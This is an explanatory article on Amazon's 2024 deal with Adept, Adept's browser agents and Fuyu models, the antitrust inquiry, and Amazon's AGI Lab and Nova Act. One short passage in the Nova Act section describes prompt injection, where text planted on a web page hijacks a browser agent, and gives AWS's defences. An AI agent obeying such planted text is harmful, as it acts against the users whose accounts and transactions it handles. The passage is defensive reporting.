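# Amazon's 2024 deal with Adept and David Luan's AGI Lab

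## What did Adept build, and why did it seek a deal?

Adept, a San Francisco startup that began work in January 2022, built AI systems to operate ordinary business software for people. In late June 2024, Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, four other co-founders and much of the staff, and licensed Adept's technology without buying the company. Luan then led Amazon's AGI Lab, a research group that built a browser agent called Nova Act. He left in February 2026, and that July Amazon announced that it would close the San Francisco site.

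An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking and typing in a browser, instead of only answering in text. In computer use, an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, here text and images such as screenshots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, though definitions differ and Luan has his own.

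### Luan and his co-founders

Luan started his first company, Dextro, in college. It sold a service for recognising what was happening in live video. He joined Axon as director of AI when Dextro was sold. He was then roughly the thirtieth person to join OpenAI, where he became vice president of engineering, according to him and his hosts in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a March 2024 Latent Space podcast interview. His teams there worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told Heath in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* that he then led Google's large language model effort, which trained the model PaLM.

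Researchers in Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, had credits to spend on computing time, so anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan told Latent Space that this was why OpenAI got to GPT-3 first, although Google had more computing power and had invented the underlying technology. Before he led Adept, which was short of computing power, Luan already believed that concentrating it decides these races.

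Most of Adept's founding team left Google near the end of 2021. The team included seven Google Brain alumni, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, was lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most modern language models. Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, co-invented the Transformer. Parmar told Kahn (*A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, 2022) that she left because Google set up its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds of product.

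Adept launched on April 26, 2022, with $65 million in funding. The founders told Tech Brew they hoped to have their first customers within a year, and Vaswani wanted millions of people to be using its models within three or four. In late 2022 he and Parmar left to start Essential AI, which pursued a similar idea of agents for business, according to Garfinkle and Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*. The venture firm Greylock, in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, had presented its backing of Adept as a partnership with Luan, Vaswani and Parmar, and of those three only Luan remained within a year of the launch.

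In March 2023 Adept announced that it had raised another $350 million in a round that General Catalyst led with Spark Capital. Anonymous sources told Forbes that the round valued the company at at least $1 billion. The two rounds add up to $415 million, though Luan later put the total at $450 million.

### ACT-1

Adept gave its first public demonstration, a modest one, in 2022. A user asked in plain English for the name and population of every country, and the software pulled them from a database. The user asked for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries, and then complained that the labels were hard to read. The software angled the labels, which Kahn found remarkable because the user had not said what made them hard to read.

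ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, followed on September 14, 2022, and worked on the open web instead of a database. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) outlines a model that operated through a Chrome extension. The user typed a request into a text box, and the extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, in a form that Adept intended to work across different websites. The model then chose an element on the page, such as a button or search field, and an action, such as clicking or typing. It could also scroll. The extension carried out the action, the model received a rendering of the changed page, and the cycle repeated until the task was done.

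In the best-known example, a user typed a request for a Houston house for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 went to the property site Redfin, clicked on the right parts of the page and typed in a search, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *New AI assistant can browse, search, and use web apps*. The request didn't explain how to use Redfin, so the model had to turn "family of 4" into something the site could search for and find where to enter it. Luan said in 2024 that the Redfin search had since become a standard first demonstration for other people's agents.

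Other videos showed ACT-1 carrying out longer series of actions. In one, it found a refrigerator for under $1,000 on Craigslist and contacted the seller through Gmail, according to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*. In another, one typed sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records.

Before launch, the founders had planned to train the model using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, along with instructional videos, message boards and tutorials. There is less evidence about how ACT-1 itself was trained. A commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be one of its developers wrote that the team had used "a combination of human demonstrations and feedback data", according to a news article copied at cur.at. People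 operated the software while custom tools recorded the screen and their actions, and the model learned to imitate them.

Imitation has a known weakness. In Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), Luan said that a model that copies behaviour does roughly what it has seen in its training data and tends to act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Websites change constantly, so unfamiliar pages are common. Human feedback was meant to help. Adept called ACT-1 "highly coachable" and showed a video of it fixing a faulty spreadsheet formula after a user typed one hint. The video doesn't show whether the model would have got the next formula right without a hint, as a working product that learned from feedback would need to.

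More importantly, Adept gave no success rate, number of attempts or set of test tasks for its ACT-1 demonstrations, and it sped up the videos because the model was slow. It promised a technical post with much more detail, but its list of announcements, which runs to May 2024, contains no such post. When OpenAI later released its own browser agent, it reported that the agent completed 58.1% of the tasks in one standard collection and 87% in another, easier one. Nobody outside Adept could tell how ACT-1 would have scored on similar tests.

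This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because errors compound across steps. If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. In 2024, Luan used the same figure to describe how often the many impressive agent demonstrations that followed ACT-1 worked when people tried them.

### Reading the screen: Persimmon and Fuyu

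Luan said ACT-1 had shown that a large model could operate a computer, but that doing so reliably required a fast model that understood screens well. When Adept started, there was no multimodal model it could use. He compared this to starting an internet company in 2000 and having to get your own chips made. So Adept trained its own models and released some of them. Persimmon-8B, released in September 2023, was a text-only language model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), under a licence that allowed free commercial use. Fuyu-8B, released in October 2023, could also process images.

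Most multimodal models of the time paired a language model with a separately trained image encoder, which converted pictures into a form the language model could use. Developers then trained the two together, first on low-resolution images and sometimes again on sharper ones, according to Data Phoenix's *Adept is open sourcing its small multimodal model Fuyu-8B*. This design suits screenshots poorly because screens come in many shapes, and shrinking one to a fixed size blurs the small text an agent has to read.

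Fuyu-8B had no image encoder. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* gives the method:

1. Cut the image into patches.
2. Pass each patch through a single linear projection (one matrix multiplication), which turns its pixel values into a list of numbers of the kind the model uses for a piece of text.
3. Feed the patches in row by row, left to right, with a special marker at the end of each row.

The marker lets the model identify where each row ends, so a wide screenshot can have longer rows and a tall one can have more of them. The same model can therefore take images of any size without a separate training stage for high resolution.

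The simplification made the model weaker on ordinary pictures. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, Fuyu-8B scored 74.2, against 79.5 for Qwen-VL, a ten-billion-parameter rival. On AI2D, which tests the reading of diagrams, Fuyu-8B scored slightly higher, 64.5 to 62.3. Diagrams probably mattered more than photographs to a company that wanted to read software screens. Luan said Adept had not trained the public Fuyu models on its own collection of charts, tables, invoices and user interfaces, so its in-house models were probably more capable than the released one.

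Fuyu-Heavy, announced in January 2024, scaled up the same design after four months of work. Adept (2024) called it the world's third-most-capable multimodal model, behind GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra, which it said were 10 to 20 times bigger. These are the scores it published for tests with images, beside two of Google's models of the day:

| Test | Questions about | Fuyu-Heavy | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra |
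|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | college-level problems with images | 48.3 | 47.9 | 59.4 |
| VQAv2 | photographs | 76.2 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| AI2D | diagrams | 81.2 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| ChartQA | plots and charts | 75.4 | 74.1 | 80.8 |

Fuyu-Heavy beat Gemini Pro by 0.4 points on MMMU, the result Adept put first in its announcement. Its diagram score is more impressive, because there Fuyu-Heavy beat a model that Adept believed to be at least ten times larger. Adept described Fuyu-Heavy and Gemini Pro as roughly on par on text alone. That is accurate for general knowledge (72.1 against 71.8 on the MMLU test) but generous for programming, where Fuyu-Heavy scored 58.0 and Gemini Pro 67.7.

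All of these models are now only of historical interest. Their scores measured how well a model answers questions about a picture, but Adept's customers wanted to know how often an agent finishes a job. Adept said it tested its models internally as agents, but it published none of those results.

### Few customers, expensive models

Adept's commercial product was less visible than its public releases. Luan told Latent Space that Adept was an enterprise company whose customers were Fortune 500 companies and large late-stage startups. Their employees could hand long routine workflows to the model, watch several agents at once, and step in where one got stuck. One customer's workflow ended with a truck setting off for an address, which illustrates why 60% was not enough. Luan also said that Adept was "completely sold out for Q1", meaning that it had no capacity to take on more customers.

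Three months later Garfinkle and Goldman wrote that Adept had struggled to win major commercial customers. Both statements could be true, since a small company that sets up each customer by hand can run out of capacity with very few customers. There are no customer or revenue figures to settle the question. The public record suggests that the product was still in its early days. Adept Experiments, a browser tool that opened to the public in November 2023, was a place to try out design ideas rather than the product itself, and Adept still planned to release a full agent tool in 2024, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

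Meanwhile, much larger companies were building competing models. In May 2024 The Information reported that Adept's leaders had in recent months discussed a sale or strategic partnership with large technology companies, including Meta, though its source thought an acquisition unlikely. It also cited the high cost of training and running models.

Adept's next reported talks were with Microsoft, which was already an investor, had a commercial agreement with Adept, and had supplied the computing cluster that trained Fuyu-Heavy. Garfinkle and Goldman reported the talks on June 18, 2024, citing three sources. Two of the three said that Adept had signed a term sheet, a preliminary outline of a deal, for something other than a standard acquisition. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that his company had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part".

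That firmly rules out a purchase, but not quite what the two sources described. Three months earlier, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of another startup, Inflection, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology without buying the company. It never became public whether Microsoft had something similar in mind for Adept, because Amazon made its own deal within two weeks.

Adept explained its decision in a blog post, which GeekWire quoted in *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Continuing with both general intelligence and an enterprise product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models" rather than on its agents. This is in tension with Luan's argument in March that companies selling foundation models would be squeezed between free models from Meta and the spending of the largest firms, while Adept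 was safe because its business was agents. But Adept trained the foundation models its agents ran on, so it faced much of the same expense. By June 23, days before the Amazon deal, Luan was predicting on the podcast 20VC that only five to seven foundation model providers would survive.

He was blunter a year later, when he worked for Amazon and had reasons to speak well of the move. He told Heath that the rising price of computing power and talent had been "one of the biggest drivers" of the deal. He thought each research problem remaining before AGI would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Even at the low end of that estimate, all the money Adept had ever raised would have covered less than a twentieth of one cluster. The alternatives were to sell small models or to help companies run agents on someone else's model, and he didn't want to do either.

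## What did Amazon get, and what was left of Adept?

Adept announced the deal in a blog post on Friday, June 28, 2024, dividing its original plan between two groups. The founders would keep pursuing general intelligence at Amazon, according to Verdict, which quoted the post, and the remaining employees would build products for businesses. The deal combined licensing and hiring, like Microsoft's with Inflection.

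### The people

Rohit Prasad, a former head of the Alexa voice assistant, led Amazon's AGI organisation and reported to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*. In a memo to staff that Amazon gave to GeekWire, Prasad explained the arrangement and named four co-founders besides Luan: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Luan would lead the AGI Autonomy team and report to Prasad. Most of the other hires would report through Luan, but a few product designers went to Devices & Services under Mark Yoshitake.

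Luan also took over Automations, an existing Amazon team under Shiv Vitaladevuni. Prasad wrote that the team would keep using foundation models to automate whole workflows "in virtual and physical environments", so Luan's job at Amazon covered more than browser agents from the start.

Much of Adept's ability to build models went with the founders. Seven people signed its announcement of Fuyu-8B, and Prasad's memo names three of them (Elsen, Nye and Odena). The same three head the list of names on the Persimmon-8B announcement. Prasad didn't name the less senior hires, so more of the Fuyu team may have moved.

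He described them as "a few other deeply talented team members", which understates how many Amazon hired. GeekWire found about 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn, though Adept wouldn't give its own count, and Amazon said about 20 would stay. Those numbers would suggest that Amazon hired 80%, the figure Heath first published in *This is Big Tech's playbook for swallowing the AI industry*. Heath then corrected it to "close to" 66%, the figure from an Amazon spokesperson.

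If 66% of Adept's employees moved to Amazon and the other 20 stayed, Adept had about 60 employees, of whom about 40 moved. That total is probably closer to the truth than 100, because LinkedIn counts anyone who lists a company as their employer, including people who have left and not updated their profiles. But Adept could have had 100 employees, with 66 moving to Amazon, 20 staying and 14 leaving for other jobs. *Amazon Onboards Adept* also puts the share hired at two thirds, though it may be repeating Amazon's figure.

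### The licence and the money

Prasad said Amazon was licensing Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models and "a few datasets". He expected them to speed up Amazon's work on agents that automate software workflows. He didn't say which datasets. Recordings of people operating software, like those that reportedly trained ACT-1, would have been useful to a company starting on agents.

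Amazon's licence was non-exclusive. Adept still owned the technology, could build on it, and could license the same models and data to Amazon's competitors. Adept said its products would keep running on its "existing state-of-the-art in-house models", along with its own data, web software and infrastructure.

Adept kept full rights to its existing technology, but that technology was losing value because models go out of date quickly, and most of the people who could have replaced it had left. Adept had decided to stop raising money for foundation models, and Ramirez-Camara, in *Adept announced it will undergo substantial restructuring and refocus its business strategy*, thought it would probably stop training them as well.

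Amazon declined to disclose what it paid. The Wall Street Journal reported a licence fee of about $330 million, four fifths of the roughly $415 million that Adept had raised. Investors would still roughly recoup the $414 million they had put in, according to people briefed on the matter cited by Albergotti (2024) in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, the only direct report on the subject. Adept itself would receive around $25 million.

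Adept's co-founders didn't want their investors to lose money, so they arranged for them to be repaid out of what Amazon paid. Amazon didn't pay the investors directly. Some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw the process.

The investors' $414 million and Adept's $25 million add up to $439 million, $109 million more than the reported fee. Adept may have returned unspent cash to investors, Amazon may have paid for something besides the licence, or one of the reports may be wrong. Neither company has published the terms. Albergotti's account is better evidence of what investors received than the fee is, though it rests on anonymous sources. He doesn't report what employees who moved to Amazon or stayed at Adept got for any shares they held.

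Albergotti argued that Amazon wanted only Adept's people, not its other two assets, its enterprise sales business and its models. Amazon could have just offered them jobs, but they might want to start companies again one day, so it would have been hard for them to walk out on their investors. On this view, the hundreds of millions of dollars Amazon paid were mostly to let them leave on good terms with those investors. Amazon said the deal wasn't an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology, which fits this view. Prasad's memo gives the licence more weight, but he was unlikely to play down his new colleagues' technology while welcoming them.

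According to Albergotti, Adept's investors were unhappy because venture funds need large returns, not just their money back. Four of the five co-founders Amazon hired had left by February 2026.

### Why the deal avoided merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies that plan a large purchase of another company's shares or assets must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. In 2024 the basic threshold was $119.5 million, well below the reported fee. But Amazon bought no shares in Adept, employees aren't an asset a company can sell, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with its owner. Each part of the deal can therefore fall outside the filing rules, even if the parts together move most of a company.

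A deal that nobody had to report can still be illegal, and the agencies can investigate it, but they may not hear of it before it closes. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair since 2025, told MLex (2026) that completed deals can be difficult to unwind.

US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) cite a federal regulation that requires the agencies to look at the substance of a transaction and disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation" to file. Whether Amazon should have filed therefore depends on why it chose this structure and whether the result amounted to a purchase.

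There is plenty of suspicion, but no documentary evidence, that Amazon structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, believed that Amazon was clearly trying to avoid antitrust problems (O'Brien and Parvini, 2024, *Tech’s war for AI talent is creating a ‘massive consolidation’ problem*). Heath thought that regulators would certainly have tried to block an outright purchase, whether or not they had a strong legal case. That would give Amazon a motive, but it may also simply not have wanted to own a struggling startup, which is roughly the reason it gave.

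The critics disagree on the second point. In a July 11 letter to both agencies, Wyden, Warren and Welch (2024) wrote that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company" and avoided the required filings. Coyle disagreed with that description and called the deal "a straight up poach". He said companies have always raided each other for staff, and he teaches a case from the 1950s in which people who left a New York advertising agency took roughly 100 others with them. But he was speaking three weeks before Albergotti reported the repayment. A company that raids another for staff doesn't normally repay the other company's investors, so the payment makes the deal look more like a purchase than Coyle allowed.

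The senators also raised a conflict of interest. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which was competing with Adept to build large general-purpose models, so the deal weakened a rival of a company Amazon had invested in. That is true, but Adept was a weak rival by June 2024. It had few customers and had concluded that it couldn't keep paying for its own models. Michael Cusumano, a business professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to O'Brien and Parvini that Adept may have seen no future for itself and would probably have preferred a full acquisition. If he is right, blocking the deal wouldn't have saved a competitor.

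The senators had a stronger case for their wider worry, that large companies would absorb one promising startup after another if regulators allowed the practice. Cusumano also saw something new in the practice, because the startup keeps functioning but no longer really competes. Any remedy would still have to allow for workers' freedom to change jobs. The FTC itself had argued in 2023 that talented people should be able to move freely between AI companies.

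Amazon didn't respond when O'Brien and Parvini asked about the letter.

### The FTC's inquiry

Within a week of the letter, Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* reported that the agency had asked Amazon for more information. CNBC confirmed the story with its own source. The inquiry was informal, and informal inquiries don't always lead to an official investigation. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment to Reuters.

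Warren and colleagues later wrote that the senators' letter had prompted the inquiry. It may have, but neither Reuters nor CNBC gave it as the reason. The FTC was already investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection, so it could easily have decided to look into Amazon's deal without the letter.

The FTC has announced no result. In February 2026 the senators still called the matter an informal inquiry and mentioned no finding, complaint or closure. That month, GeekWire wrote only that the agency had reportedly examined the deal in 2024. The FTC may have dropped the matter without announcing it, as it can with an informal inquiry.

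The FTC's later statements suggest that it never settled the general question. In January 2026, 18 months after the questions to Amazon, Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to examine" deals of this kind, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) warned clients that authorities might still ask whether a completed deal should have gone through the filing process, but its main concern was new and recent deals. In March, after a court had thrown out a revised version of the FTC's merger-notification rules, the agency asked for public comments on the rules and included questions about these deals, according to Fortes's *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires* (2026).

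In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex that the agency was getting better at finding such deals before they closed, and was still studying whether its tools were sufficient. He said the companies believed "they don't have to file with us at all". He also thought that companies buying AI technology more often want to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. That reasoning would favour Amazon, though he wasn't discussing Adept.

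Such deals had become much larger by December 2025, when Nvidia's licence from the chip designer Groq was announced. Warren and colleagues put its value at $20 billion, about 60 times the reported Adept fee.

### Adept after the deal

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Both had run companies before. Adept had about 20 people left, some customers, and its technology, which it still owned. If Albergotti's figure is right, it also had about $25 million, which could keep a small software company going for a while but was far too little to train competitive foundation models.

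Adept's announcement mentioned "happy beta customers" and use in "mission-critical production environments", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. Adept said the software had automated workflows of up to dozens of steps in those environments, but again gave no success rate, and "beta" suggests that the product was still in testing. Reuters reported that Adept had released some open models but "failed to launch successful commercial products".

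Adept now planned to focus entirely on agents and work with partners that wanted to add them to their products. Albergotti thought Adept could still build a business around enterprise sales, using open-source models and other companies' models. This is close to the alternative Luan had not wanted for himself.

One piece of work from this period is public, a scripting language called Adept Workflow Language for building agents that work on websites. The product team published a post about it on August 23, 2024. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* describes how a user can write a short program that asks the model about what is on the screen, stores the answers, and uses "if" statements to decide what happens next. For example, a script could have the model read the total on an invoice and send the invoice to a manager only if the total was above a set limit. The user also doesn't have to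 deal with the code underneath each web page.

ACT-1 had to work out every step from one typed sentence. A script fixes most of the steps in advance, so the model has fewer chances to go wrong, but somebody has to write the script. The language may be older than the deal, because the undated guide links it to Adept Experiments, which had opened seven months earlier.

The public record of Adept ends with that post, published eight weeks after the deal. It is the newest entry on Adept's blog, and a second version of the blog, at a different Adept address, stops at the same date. Neither has news of a later product, a change of leadership, a sale or a closure. Brock's company may have shut down, or it may have kept serving a few customers without publishing anything.

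## What did Luan's lab at Amazon build, and how did it end?

In December 2024, about five months after Luan joined Amazon, he and Pieter Abbeel, a UC Berkeley professor, announced the AGI Lab, with Luan as its head. Abbeel had joined Amazon through the same kind of deal earlier that year, when the company licensed the technology of his robotics startup, Covariant, and hired its team. In Amazon's announcement, the two wrote that the lab would start with the basic abilities agents need to act in "the digital and physical worlds".

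They wanted agents that could learn from human feedback, correct their own mistakes and work out what a person was trying to achieve. They were especially interested in combining language models with reinforcement learning, in learned world models (which predict the results of an action), and in extending agents to physical environments.

Luan planned to keep the lab small so that each person had more computing power, in response to the way Google had scattered its own. The lab started with the Adept hires and advertised for "a few dozen" more people, including some from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance. It had about 80 people at its peak, according to The Information, as cited by GeekWire. If about 40 of Adept's staff had moved to Amazon, at least half the lab at its peak came from elsewhere.

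### Short instructions joined by code

Amazon released Nova Act to developers as a research preview in March 2025. It works in smaller steps than ACT-1 did. Amazon said that agents pursuing high-level goals "still require constant human hovering and supervision", so developers write a Python program that gives Nova Act a series of short instructions in plain English.

The toolkit's guide, Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, has the example of a trip to Houston. Asking for a cheap hotel, a rental car and a lunch booking all at once is the wrong way to do it. The most careful version has separate instructions, roughly as follows:

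1. Search for hotels for two adults between the chosen dates.
2. Sort them by average customer review.
3. Book the first one that costs $100 or less, and return its address.
4. Book a restaurant near that address.
5. Find the closest car rental company and rent a small car.

The program stores the hotel's address and inserts it into the later instructions, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. As in Adept Workflow Language, the program can also use the model's answers about a page, such as whether the user is logged in, to decide what to do next. Amazon suggests entering passwords through Playwright, an ordinary browser-control tool, rather than through the model.

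To carry out each instruction, the model goes through the same observe-and-act cycle as ACT-1, but it works from screenshots. A task can run to at most 100 steps, according to *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon found that Nova Act was most reliable on tasks of fewer than 30 steps.

A person can step in to give an approval or take over the browser. For an approval, the software sends a screenshot to a reviewer, who answers yes or no or picks from a few options. In a takeover, a person controls the browser live, for example to solve a CAPTCHA. Developers have to build these checks into their own programs, and AWS recommends them for sensitive operations such as financial transactions.

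Human checks also help guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page to hijack the agent. AWS trained Nova Act to resist such attacks but says it can't guarantee it will block them all. AWS advises developers to restrict which sites the agent can visit.

### Training on replica websites

When Amazon launched Nova Act, it expressed the same doubts about imitation as Luan. It said fine-tuning a language model on simple demonstrations wasn't enough, and that agents needed reinforcement learning across many environments. It called the first Nova Act an early checkpoint in a much longer course of training.

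In December 2025 Amazon said that Nova Act now used a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, one of its smaller general models. It had practised thousands of tasks in hundreds of simulated web environments, according to Amazon. Amazon called these environments "RL gyms" in *Building AI agents that actually work* and said they imitated customer-record systems, travel sites and project-management tools. An agent can make mistakes in a simulation, such as booking the wrong flight, without costing anyone money.

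Amazon trained the model together with the software that carries out its actions in the browser. This might help because, as Garg reported in *Introducing REAL Bench*, other agents that worked from screenshots often clicked somewhere they hadn't planned to.

Amazon compared the method to a chess program that becomes a grandmaster by playing itself. The comparison is inexact, because a replica website only approximates a customer's, whereas a chess program practises the same game it will later play. Amazon still relied partly on imitation, fine-tuning the model on data from human annotators. AWS said that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model explore and to help it recover when something unexpected happened.

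### Why 95% per step isn't enough

Errors compound, so longer tasks are harder still. If a task takes 20 independent steps and one failed step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. To finish 90% of such tasks, it needs to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

Splitting a task into stages can make it much more likely to succeed. If each of the same 20 steps works 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. If the steps are divided into five stages of four, each stage works about 81% of the time. When the program catches every failure and retries the failed stage once, each stage's success rate rises to about 96.6%, and the whole task succeeds about 84% of the time. This only works for stages that are safe to repeat, such as a search. Repeating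 a hotel booking could leave the user with two rooms.

Real steps aren't independent, however. Some websites are much easier than others, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. An agent that gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half still averages 95% per step, but it finishes about 56% of 20-step tasks. An agent may also recover from a wrong click.

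The calculation is too optimistic for other reasons too. An agent that can't operate a particular calendar will probably fail again on the second try, so retries help less than they should. Success rates for isolated clicks also leave out much of the difficulty of a long task, such as deciding what to do next and recognising when the task is complete.

### The launch scores

Amazon's published launch scores were for isolated actions of this kind. Its own team tested Nova Act, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-using agent, CUA:

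| Test | What the model had to operate | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | text elements on a web page | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | icons and other visual elements | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | various web page elements | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Nova Act scored highest on both ScreenSpot tests and lowest on GroundUI Web, although Amazon listed GroundUI Web among the tests on which it had achieved "best-in-class performance". Amazon gave the rival models simple prompts. It said other prompts hadn't improved their scores, but more work on the prompts might.

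Nova Act's lead on text elements matters more in tasks with many steps. If a task consisted of 20 clicks on text elements, and each succeeded independently, Nova Act would finish it 28% of the time and Claude 12%, both too low for a business.

An article excerpted by the newsletter 1440 pointed out that Amazon hadn't used more common tests of whole tasks, such as WebVoyager. Amazon believed that the best models finished only 30% to 60% of whole browser tasks, so it made sense to get the building blocks right first. It reported scores above 90% on its internal tests of date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, which often trip up other models.

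### The 90% figure

When Nova Act became generally available on December 2, 2025, Amazon said it achieved 90% reliability on workflows that early customers had built. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* described this as "over 90% task reliability at scale". If that is right, it is a big improvement on the roughly 60% Luan had estimated for impressive agent demonstrations in 2024.

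Amazon didn't say how rivals performed on the same workflows, how many workflows or runs its figure was based on, or how long the workflows were. Early customers probably kept the workflows that worked and dropped some that didn't, which would raise the average. The average also doesn't show whether every workflow fails one time in ten, or nine always work and the tenth never does. The second case is much easier for customers to manage, because they can do the tenth workflow by hand.

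Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* had already reported "90%+ end-to-end reliability" for early business customers during a limited preview, so the figure can't be used to tell whether Nova Act improved between the preview and general release. Customers may have moved on to harder work in the meantime. AWS advises customers to measure reliability on their own workflows.

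### REAL Bench

The best-known claim for Nova Act concerns REAL Bench, a test from Garg's company, AGI, Inc. Despite its name, the company is separate from Amazon's lab. The original version of the test had 112 tasks on replicas of 11 popular websites. For a task such as making a booking, the test compares the final state of the site with the correct one. If the task is to find information, a language model judges the answer. Agents get no partial credit. In AGI, Inc.'s first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning completed 41.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's CUA completed 7.1%.

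In December 2025, Amazon said that Nova Act outperformed other models on both versions of REAL Bench and on WorkArena L1, which tests routine work in business software. Two months later, Luan wrote that it was satisfying to see Nova Act "at the top of agent research leaderboards like REALBench", according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. Developers can submit their own agents' results to the REAL Bench leaderboard.

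The task-by-task results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, the closest thing to an outside check, rank the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first with 74.7%. Nova Act 1.0 is eighth with 63.5%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 61.8%.

This doesn't prove Luan wrong. He may have meant a newer version of Nova Act, and not every model attempted every task in the Stanford data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning appears twice, scoring 71.8% and 41.1%, so the choice of tasks and the software around a model can matter more than the model. Nova Act's first place on REAL Bench remains a claim by Amazon and Luan. The test probably also suited Nova Act because it had trained on replica websites.

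### Customers

Luan named Hertz, 1Password and Amazon as users of Nova Act. Amazon published statements from Hertz and 1Password executives confirming that their companies used it. These statements are good evidence of use but weaker evidence of how well Nova Act worked.

Hertz used Nova Act to test its website by making, changing and cancelling reservations. Mu Qiao, a senior director of software engineering there, said work that "used to take weeks now takes hours" and that Hertz was releasing software five times faster. The password manager company 1Password used a single prompt to handle sign-in pages on hundreds of websites. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant used Nova Act for web tasks when a service offered no direct connection.

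Testing is a low-risk job for an agent, because a failed run usually wastes only some time. Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, reduced the risk further by having Nova Act work out each test once and ordinary software replay the steps, which is three times faster and uses no AI. If the page changes, the system adapts the test.

Sola Systems, a startup that automates office work, used it for harder work. Its customers' processes include reconciling payments and updating medical records, and its chief executive, Jessica Wu, said these processes ran hundreds of thousands of times a month "where errors aren't acceptable". At Amazon's average reliability of 90%, even 100,000 runs would mean 10,000 failures a month. Either Sola did much better than that average, or people and other software were catching many failures.

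Amazon also highlighted a single instruction that led to "93 reliable agent steps" in a project to register people for public benefits, but it didn't say how often such runs succeeded. If each step worked 99% of the time, again assuming the steps are independent, a run of 93 steps would succeed 39% of the time.

### Departures and closure

Adept's founders began leaving Amazon before the lab formally existed. Erich Elsen left after four months and became a principal research scientist at the data company Databricks, according to GeekWire. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye stayed for about a year before joining Meta as research scientists. By the time Nova Act became generally available, only two of the five co-founders, Luan and Kelsey Szot, remained.

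Rohit Prasad, Luan's boss, left Amazon at the end of 2025. Peter DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who ran its custom chip and quantum computing work, took over the AGI organisation that December. On February 24, 2026, Luan announced that he would leave at the end of the week to start something new, because he thought AGI was close. According to *Agents, codebases, and teams* (Khandelwal, 2026), Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept hire, then led the lab.

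In July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs across its AGI organisation, and The Information reported that the San Francisco lab was closing. By then more than a dozen of the Adept hires had left. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the closure as Amazon's retreat from the race to build the best models. Amazon told GeekWire that it was closing the San Francisco site but that its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Affected employees could look for other jobs at Amazon.

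The press account is more accurate about the lab, though Amazon's better describes the company's research as a whole. Luan and Abbeel had announced a San Francisco team, built around Adept's staff, to work on agents. By the end of July it had lost its first head, its site and many of those staff. CRN had described the group as also working in Boston, so some of it may have survived. Neither account includes how many people moved to Abbeel's group.

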